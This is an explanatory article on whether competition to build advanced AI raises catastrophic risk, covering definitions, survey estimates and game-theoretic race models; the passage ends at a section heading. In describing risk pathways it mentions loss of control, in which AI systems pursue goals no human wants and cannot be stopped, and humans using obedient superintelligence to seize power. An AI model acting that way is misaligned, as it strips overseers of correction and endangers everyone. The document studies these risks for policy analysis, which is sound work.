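# Does racing for control of advanced AI raise the risk of catastrophe?

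## What the claim says and what counts as a catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and some governments are competing to be first to build systems that match or exceed human experts across most fields. A system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one far beyond that level is called superintelligence. The competition is a race when each side gains from building such systems before its rivals and so has a reason to go faster than it otherwise would. Many researchers, company leaders and officials say that racing makes a catastrophe more likely during the transition, the period in which AI goes from automating some expert work to exceeding human experts across most fields.

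The claim is that competition to control advanced AI adds to the danger. This is narrower than the general worry about AI, since a person can think advanced AI is dangerous no matter who builds it or how quickly. In 2023 a large number of leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the statement as a reason to take such warnings seriously, but it does not mention competition.

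Definitions of a catastrophe vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gave its expert panel a much lower threshold: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. A large cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. In the broad usage, catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. It includes existential risk, which is the chance of harm that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

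Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also counts a permanent dystopia, in which everyone might stay alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the collapse of a civilization could kill billions but would not necessarily cause extinction, because people live scattered across the globe and some depend little on modern infrastructure.

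### Riskier than what

The claim that a race makes catastrophe more likely means that the chance of catastrophe is higher with the race than under some alternative. People who make the claim often don't specify the alternative, and there are at least three possibilities.

A single developer has no rival to outrun, but it can still be careless, and it has no competitor to expose its mistakes or check its power. Developers that coordinate remain business rivals but agree to hold back together. In a slower race, developers still compete but advance less quickly, perhaps because a regulator imposes the same tests on everyone. If one developer stops on its own, the others may keep racing. A race could easily be more dangerous than coordination but less dangerous than a reckless monopoly.

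The answer also depends on whose losses one counts. Suppose that a faster schedule earns a firm $10 billion and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the firm's own value of $500 billion. The firm's expected loss is $5 billion, so it expects to profit from going faster, whatever the disaster would cost everybody else. The hazard externality is the part of the danger that one developer's speed creates for others, and that the developer therefore ignores. Slowing down raises the same problem, according to Saeri and colleagues, because a developer that does so to invest in safety bears the competitive cost alone, while society at large gets most of the benefit.

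### How a race could end in catastrophe

The best-known way racing could raise the risk is by reducing safety work. This argument assumes a speed-safety trade-off, in which time, computing power or staff spent on safety slows capability progress. Grey and Segerie, drawing on earlier work by Askell and colleagues, describe one company shortening its testing in the expectation of gaining on the others, which then shorten theirs to keep up. Every company ends up testing less than it would have liked, and their relative positions barely change. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a longer sequence, in which a company under pressure saves money on information security, someone leaks or steals its system, and a malicious user ends up with it.

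Competition does not always make companies neglect safety. Grey and Segerie point to drug companies, which compete hard to reach the market but seldom cut safety, because regulators must approve each drug and failures bring lawsuits and ruined reputations. If the same holds for AI, the damage comes from rivalry combined with weak rules and weak liability, and a race under strong rules might do much less harm.

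If racing brings dangerous systems forward, even a developer that keeps its full safety budget has fewer months in which to use it. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and argue that racing would shorten the time the whole world has to work on it. More money cannot always make up for the lost time, since some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Institutions need time as well. Grey and Segerie recall that financial firms adopted algorithmic trading before markets had adequate circuit breakers, which contributed to flash crashes. The remedy for this lack of time is pacing, which means deliberately holding capability progress to a speed that safety work can match.

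Both of these routes lead mainly to loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that no human wants and people can no longer stop them. War or sabotage between rivals could happen even if AI systems stay under human control. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, may attack the rival's programme before that happens. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe an accidental war, in which several militaries automate their responses to keep pace with one another and a false alarm sets off retaliation faster than officers can step in.

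Finally, a company, a government or a faction within either could win the race and use its decisive strategic advantage to take power and keep it. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence might contain dictators abroad but also empower them at home. Solving alignment would not protect against this, because a would-be ruler could use an obedient superintelligence to seize power.

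Evidence on this last route is thin. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see about a 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. A race might bring about such rapid progress, but a democracy can decline for many other reasons and can also recover.

### Where the race sits among the risks

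Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks into four sources, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), the AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental), and rogue AIs (internal). They treat the race as a source of risk separate from loss of control. It includes autonomous weapons, corner-cutting, and companies handing more and more decisions to machines because their competitors do.

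Rendall and colleagues list three risks of racing for a state: it may be overtaken, it may provoke a war, and humanity may lose control of the technology. Being overtaken is a loss for the country that comes second, but unlike the other two, it becomes a catastrophe for humanity only if the winner does something terrible with its victory.

Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects. They treat race dynamics as an amplifier that makes all of these risks more likely and more severe, not as a separate risk. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 8 percent without a race and 12 percent with one. The race adds four percentage points. But if the catastrophe happened, an investigator would record loss of control as the immediate cause, so a tally of immediate causes would omit the race's contribution.

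This difficulty affects an experiment by Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He asked 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, a survey question on existential risk and required each to choose a main cause from the four in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. Rogue AI made up 88 percent of the answers and the AI race 10 percent. A race that led to loss of control fits either category, so the split is weak evidence of how much racing matters. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written.

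Saeri and colleagues' panel shows how much the ranking can depend on how the question is asked. The 272 experts rated 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", meaning competition among developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. Experts in that area gave it a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. But when everyone on the panel picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

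The amplifier view fits the claim best of these framings, because it concerns how the other dangers change when developers race. Treating the race as a separate source risks double counting, since Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways a race increases the danger from the other three sources.

### Fear of losing and fear of losing control

Two people can agree on every fact about a race and still disagree about whether to run it, because they fear different catastrophes. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown. He told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the biggest danger is capture and centralized control of AI. Someone who shares his view will want to know who is likely to end up in control, while someone who most fears losing control of AI will want to know how fast the front-runner is moving and will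 take little comfort from its nationality.

We can put the disagreement in numbers using an example from Hendrycks and colleagues. In it, military leaders believe that building a certain AI weapon carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and that not building it carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Extinction counts as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of *e*, a number between 0 and 1. Models of AI races use a similar quantity called enmity, which measures how much worse a team finds a rival's success than its own, from 0 (indifference) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

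The expected loss is then 0.10 from building the weapon and 0.99 × *e* from refraining. These are equal when *e* is about 0.10, so a leader will build the weapon if they think defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction.

The calculation assumes that refraining removes the danger of extinction. If the enemy builds the same weapon with the same 10 percent risk, refraining leaves that risk in place and adds near-certain defeat, so building looks better at any value of *e* above zero. If both sides kept an agreement not to build it, they would avoid both the extinction risk and defeat. Each leader can therefore be right that racing is better than holding back alone, even though both would be better off coordinating.

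### Conditional risk, hazard and cumulative risk

Published figures on AI catastrophe measure different things, and a comparison between them can go wrong before anyone disagrees about AI.

Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds the advanced system. The risk over a stated period also depends on how likely someone is to build it within that period. Suppose that the conditional risk of superintelligence is 20 percent, that the chance of its arrival by 2030 is 30 percent, and that any catastrophe would follow promptly. The risk by 2030 is then 6 percent. A race that doubles the chance of arrival by 2030 raises the risk by that date to 12 percent, even if the system is as safe as before. If the same system would otherwise have arrived in 2035, the race has made the danger come sooner but has not increased the total risk. To do that, it must also make the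 system more dangerous when it arrives, for instance by leaving less time for alignment research.

Hazard is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is

risk = 1 − e^(−*H*)

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a risk of about 11.3 percent. The result falls short of 12 percent because only a world that has survived the earlier months is exposed to the later ones.

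Solving the same formula for the cumulative hazard gives *H* = −ln(1 − risk). A risk of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. Halving that hazard lowers the risk to 50 percent rather than 37.5 percent, because much of a very high hazard is redundant, only adding ways to cause a catastrophe that would have happened anyway. When the risk is low, halving the hazard nearly halves the risk, so a 10 percent risk falls to about 5.1 percent.

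Going slower is not necessarily safer, because a slower transition can prolong the hazard. In the hypothetical cases below, the hazard lasts only until the transition ends.

| Hazard per month | Length of transition | Cumulative hazard | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 months | 0.12 | 11.3% |
| 0.5% | 24 months | 0.12 | 11.3% |
| 0.5% | 36 months | 0.18 | 16.5% |
| 0.25% | 36 months | 0.09 | 8.6% |

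Making the transition three times as long lowers the total risk only if the monthly hazard falls to less than a third of its original level. Supporters of pacing have to believe that safety work in the extra months reduces it that much, which opponents can deny while accepting everything in the table.

### Where the published probabilities come from

The most cited numbers come from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In response to one version of the question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean was higher because some answers were far above the median; according to Kauk, the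 middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The question specified no time period and did not assume a race or any other condition.

Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put at least a 10 percent chance on outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Retellings can add confusion. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was about 10 percent "if we keep building it". That is double the 2023 median on the general question, which did not include that condition.

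Estimates of the risk depend on who answers as much as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk. Before the talks began, their mean answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5 percent. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, whose results Saeri and colleagues cite, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent.

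Saeri and colleagues' study comes closest to estimating the risk from racing. Experts on competitive dynamics estimated a 16.6 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) that these dynamics would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as usual. The estimate fell to 7 percent with "pragmatic and cost-effective" mitigation. If the risk is constant over the sixty months, these estimates correspond to monthly hazards of about 0.30 and 0.12 percent.

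The fall is large, but it does not measure the effect of ending a race. The researchers deliberately kept their description of mitigation short, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The threshold for a catastrophe was also low. Tournament forecasts for 2030 that set the threshold at 800 million deaths ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Readers also cannot add the 24 risks together, because the same disaster could fall under several headings, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

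A second group of figures are personal judgments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two well-known ones: 20 percent from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, in 2023, and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, with no period given in the statement Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

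Williams's figure implies a hazard of about 3.3 percent a month, more than ten times the rate implied by the Delphi panel's 16.6 percent, and for a far worse outcome. It is also the only one of these judgments with a condition that bears on racing. But there is no matching figure for a world that does slow down, so we can't use it to estimate how much racing changes the risk.

Scenario inputs, such as the 10 and 99 percent in Hendrycks and colleagues' military example, are assumptions that help a reader follow an argument, and quoting them as forecasts is a mistake. Kauk's median of 10 percent across language models is a record of what the models output when asked, so it is neither a scenario input nor a forecast. Of the models' explanations, 18 percent referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

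None of these numbers measures how much a race adds to the risk. The closest question Grace and colleagues asked researchers was whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity's future, and the respondents disagreed. They agreed much more broadly that research on reducing AI risks deserves higher priority than it gets.

### Who is racing at the end of 2026

Companies are the clearest case. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compete from the United States, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek and Zhipu. Many other firms sell AI models but are not close to the lead. In November 2026, Kauk tested 241 general-purpose models from 33 developers. That same month, TVW reported that employees and leaders of major AI companies had raised concerns about the pace of the most capable systems.

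The United States government talks openly of a race. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Donald Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation of AI and stresses the importance of beating China. In September 2026 he said that whoever wins AI wins. But his administration has not always acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

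It is much less certain that China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear to be. They see no public statements of such a goal, and none of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds that people and firms tied to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is sprinting towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are arguing against an American race, and their evidence comes mostly from public behaviour, which cannot rule out a hidden programme. They also warn that China may feel forced to race if the American account becomes widely accepted.

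## Models in which rivals choose once between speed and safety

How much a developer spends on safety depends partly on what it expects its rivals to spend. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, can isolate that dependence. A modeller specifies what each side wants and knows, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side would gain by changing only its own. The resulting probability of disaster applies to a hypothetical race and is not a forecast. But the modeller can change one feature of the race at a time and see whether the danger rises or falls, which nobody can do with the real one.

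In the simplest models each side chooses once, at the start, how much safety to give up for speed.

### The Armstrong model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that much of the later work extends or disputes. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions), and its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s*, that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

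A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. At µ = 1.5, the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams is 1.5 times what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. When µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and in equilibrium the teams take almost no precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals and ranges from 0 to 1.

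In this model somebody always builds the AI, so its disaster probabilities are conditional on the AI being built. Full precautions (*s* = 1) also remove all danger, so a team with no rivals would take them and run no risk. This assumption makes competition the only source of danger. The model can therefore show which kinds of race are worse than others, but not that a race is worse than a careless monopoly.

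### Equilibrium with different amounts of information

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this when they wrote, since organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which approach would produce it. Under this assumption, all the teams face the same problem, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

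If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival raises its expected payoff from *s*(1 − *e*) to *s*, a gain of *se*, so the cut adds ε × *se*/µ to its expected payoff. But the cut also makes the team's AI less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so *s* = µ/(*ne*). If that exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions.

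With private information, each team knows its own capability *x* but not anyone else's. Stronger teams can afford more safety, so safety is an increasing function *s*(*x*). The most capable team still wins, and a team with capability *x* is the most capable with probability (*x*/µ)^(*n* − 1). Lowering safety by ε moves a team past rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *s*′) higher, where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting the gain from this equal to the cost, as before, gives

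*s* × *e* × (*n* − 1)/(1 − *s*′) = *x*

The solution is *s*(*x*) = *x*/*K*, where *K* = (*n* − 1)*e* + 1. A team with capability above *K* takes full precautions.

With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and the outcome depends on Δ, the capability gap between the top two teams. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. So the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up from overtaking, or full safety if the gap is larger than *e*.

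The overall risk is the average of 1 − *s* over all possible winners. This average is taken over the best team's capability when information is private and over the gap Δ when it is public.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*ne*) | 1 − µ/(*ne*) if µ < *ne*; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | *x*/*K* | 1 − (*n* × µ)/((*n* + 1) × *K*) if µ < *K*; otherwise *K*^*n*/((*n* + 1) × µ^*n*) |
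| Everybody's | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/((*n* + 1) × *e*) if µ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/((*n* + 1) × *e* × µ^*n*) |

At µ = 1.5 these formulas give the following risks.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Halving enmity removes the danger entirely for two teams with no information and lowers the risk in every other row. Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always helps, and suggest reducing it by building trust between groups, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

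### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Learning their own capabilities is enough to make two teams double the risk, from 0.25 to 0.50. Without that knowledge, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75. With it, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. Capability cannot exceed 1.5, so a team at that maximum chooses 0.75 and any weaker team chooses less.

A weak team cuts safety because it will probably lose, and the safety of its AI matters only if it wins. Strong teams also face pressure to cut safety. They take more precautions than weak teams, which narrows the possible range of scores from 1.5 points to 0.75. A small cut in safety therefore gets a team past more rivals than it would if the scores were more spread out.

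When information is public, the danger comes from close races. The two teams are half a point apart on average, but sometimes they are nearly level, and then the leader can stay ahead only by taking almost no precautions. Anything that narrows the gap, including copying a rival's work, therefore adds to the danger.

The risks under public and private information differ most when capability matters a lot. With two teams and *e* = 1, raising µ to 10 lowers the private-information risk to 1.3 percent, because a weak team now wins only if both teams are weak. The public-information risk is still 9.7 percent, because two strong teams can be dangerously close in capability.

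Adding teams usually raises the risk, but with private information it can lower it. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the private-information risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. Only teams with a capability below *K* cut corners, and the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be below *K*. Adding teams also raises *K*, which leads more of them to cut corners, but this matters less at high µ. Under public information, the same change raises the risk from 9.7 to 21.9 percent, because the top two teams are usually closer in capability when there are more teams.

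### When luck also decides the winner

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, and a state that is ahead in performance by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a performance advantage of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and 88 percent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the Armstrong model.

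More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. As *m* falls towards zero, both states take full precautions. In a simulated race with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Two states that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut safety if a tiny advantage settles the race, but that reason quickly disappears once luck matters. A weak state that doesn't know how far behind it is will continue to cut safety at lower values of *m*.

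So the result that publicity is dangerous holds for decisive races between bitter rivals, and it fails for many others. Even in the fully decisive case it depends on enmity. For two teams, the formulas in the table above make public information the riskier case when

µ > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/(3*e*)

provided that µ is at least 1 + *e*. At *e* = 0.5 the crossover is at about µ = 1.67. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a cube in place of the first square, which looks like a slip, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

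The decisiveness of the real AI race is hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology iterates on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search a wide space of ideas for one that works. If more computing power applied to known methods is enough to reach AGI, the race is probably near the dangerous, highly decisive end of the range. If AGI needs a new idea, the leader's advantage matters less.

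In their model, states are never safer when they know their own capability than when they don't, whatever the level of decisiveness. This result is hard to turn into policy because a developer that measures its own models for safety reasons also learns where it stands in the race.

### More firms and a prize not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of firms affects the risk of existential catastrophe, which they call "doom". Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI's arrival.

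Fragmentation makes this race more dangerous. If the same money, researchers and chips are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger fraction of its resources on speed. AGI then comes sooner, and the conditional risk of catastrophe is higher.

There is also a critical market size, a number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms keep racing even then. In an article about the work from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists teach, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

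A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth 1 to the winning firm and nothing to the others, doom is worth −4 to every firm, and any AGI carries a 25 percent chance of doom. Building AGI then has an expected value of 0.75 − 1.00 = −0.25, so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival builds it, a firm's expected value is −1.00, because the firm faces the same risk with no chance of the prize.

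More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but they lower the conditional risk when the market is below the same critical size and raise it when the market is above that size. UChicago Harris explains part of this result by saying that in a market with few players, extra resources leave developers room for safety work alongside faster progress. A plausible reason for the reversal is that a firm that values the prize will spend part of any new money on protecting it. In a crowded market, the prize is no longer worth having on average and the firm races mainly because others do, so new money goes disproportionately into keeping up with them.

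If this is right, a limit on computing power could lower the risk in a crowded industry and raise it in a concentrated one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from a believable commitment to go more slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. A cautious public project can similarly slow private competitors. A firm may sincerely want regulation while investing billions in the race, since a rule that binds everyone removes some of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

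Work by one of the same economists shows how much the answer depends on a model's assumptions. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses how much to restrict its own technology. Loosening the restrictions makes the technology more powerful, but loosening them past some unknown point triggers a catastrophe, and the least restricted technology determines the risk for everyone. A player who is more careful than the rest therefore gives up power without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and which levels are possible depends only on the preferences of the player who most wants to win.

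Here a single developer would be the safest, two rivals are the worst case, and further players make things better. With many players, one of them loosening its restrictions a little is less likely to change who wins. The pull towards recklessness is proportional to

(*N* − 1)π/(*N*(*N* + π))

where *N* is the number of players and π is the value of winning, to the keenest player, relative to the loss from a catastrophe. At π = 0.1 this is 0.024 for two players, 0.016 for five and 0.009 for ten.

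But the result holds only if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. At π = 10, the same expression rises from 0.42 with two players to 0.53 with five. Even at a low π, complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because nobody gains by being careful when someone else is not. In all the models, going from one developer to two adds danger, but the effect of adding more differs between models, so they give little general guidance on whether an industry of five firms is safer than one of three.

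### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think restraint is hopeless often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the description is correct, even two governments that fully understand the danger will race unless something outside the game changes their incentives.

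*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American policy research organization, models the race as a game between two countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of developing it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is *x*, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the catastrophic risk.

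A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c* to risk. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a coordination game, in which neither country does better by accelerating if the other holds back. With *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The payoffs to one country, for a small and a large *c*, are as follows.

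| Its own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if *c* = 5 | Payoff if *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 77 | 62 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 53 | 38 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 65 | 50 |

At *c* = 5, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the two countries end up with 65 each when they could have had 70. At *c* = 20, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is still better by the same 12 points, because the rival's choice creates the catastrophic risk and the country bears *c* either way.

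*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) generalizes this cancellation. In its model, every player's payoff includes the cost of catastrophe, but that cost cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so a worse catastrophe deters nobody. The RAND game suggests that this conclusion is too strong, because the cost cancels only for a country that expects the risk to exist whatever it does.

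Whether a country does better by holding back depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. Accelerating gains it 12 points in either case and loses it *c* only if the rival would otherwise have kept to the baseline. Holding back is therefore better when the probability of the rival's restraint, multiplied by *c*, exceeds 12. If *c* is 20, that probability has to be above 60 percent. A coordination game can still end in a race if the two sides distrust each other enough, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

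The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, on the forum LessWrong, separates the probability of doom from its severity. If winning brings a gain of *W* and doom a loss of *D*, building alone while the rival pauses is worthwhile only if the probability of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each can catch only a rabbit alone. The essay argues that several company leaders' views put them above the threshold, since Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both estimated the probability of doom at 10 percent or more.

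*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for states and calls the situation a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of the risk relative to the prize, and people disagree about that. Decision-makers act on their own estimates, which may differ, but Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same *c*. If one country thinks *c* is 5 and the other thinks it is 20, the less worried country accelerates whatever the other does. If the more worried country knows this, it accelerates too. One confident government is therefore enough to start the race, much as the keenest player sets the pace in Polborn's model.

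### How well the assumptions hold

These models differ in many ways, but they lean on a few assumptions, and their conclusions can change when someone drops one of them.

Most of these models reward the winner far more than anyone else. In the RAND game, the incentive to accelerate is proportional to *A* − *B*, so it shrinks if the country in second place can adopt AGI quickly and share the benefits. If coming second is actually better, because a follower learns from the leader's mistakes, the gain from accelerating turns negative and both countries prefer the baseline. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the limitations of their model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies firms that can wait. In their model, a first-mover advantage can cause a race to the bottom, in which firms deploy too early, and this is more likely when the firms' technologies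 are similar. But firms may also wait so that their rivals run the risky experiments, and competition then produces less deployment than would maximize their joint profits.

The speed-safety trade-off is more plausible for some kinds of work than for others. A week of testing before a release delays the release by a week. But Abraham and colleagues point out that rushing might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slow the developer down. A race also leaves less time for safety research, even if nobody cuts its budget, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities lose much of their value if the developer will not stop when a test finds one. A model that counts safety only as a share of one team's effort omits both the lost research time and the reduced value of testing, so it probably understates the harm from racing.

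Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. This fits a race in which the first powerful AI prevents all the others, but not one in which several developers test dangerous systems along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore make overall safety depend on both sides, with a weight of γ on the winner's choice and 1 − γ on the loser's. In the case without information, the equilibrium safety level is the earlier one multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*). For two states at µ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, in a fully decisive race, giving both sides equal weight cuts safety from 0.75 to 0.375 and raises the risk from 25 to about 63 percent. Safety falls because part of the benefit of each state's precautions now goes to a rival whose success it regards as worthless.

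The danger from a loser's AI can also be a reason to stay out of the race. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, its author notes that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom, pausing is the best choice when the risk is high enough, whatever the rival does. A developer that joins the race adds a second source of danger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states cannot choose not to build, so the extra danger can only make the race worse.

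The assumption that everyone chooses only once is the least realistic. Armstrong and colleagues themselves describe their equilibrium as the end of a gradual process in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. Timing also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using the technology, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. In other models, such as *Racing to Ruin*, rivals can observe each other and stop.

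Abraham and colleagues extend their game to many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Suppose the chance is 10 percent a round, *c* is 5, and the two countries earn the same from ordinary AI products whatever their pace. Played once, this game is the prisoner's dilemma in the table above. In the repeated version, suppose each country promises to accelerate permanently if the other does. A country that accelerates first gets its 12-point advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. If the rival reacts after one round, the advantage is worth 1.2 points on average, less than the 5 points the country loses from the risk, so it does better by holding back. If the rival takes six rounds to notice, the chance that AGI arrives in the meantime is about 47 percent. The advantage is then worth 5.6 points on average, so the country does better by accelerating.

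## Models in which rivals watch each other and can pause

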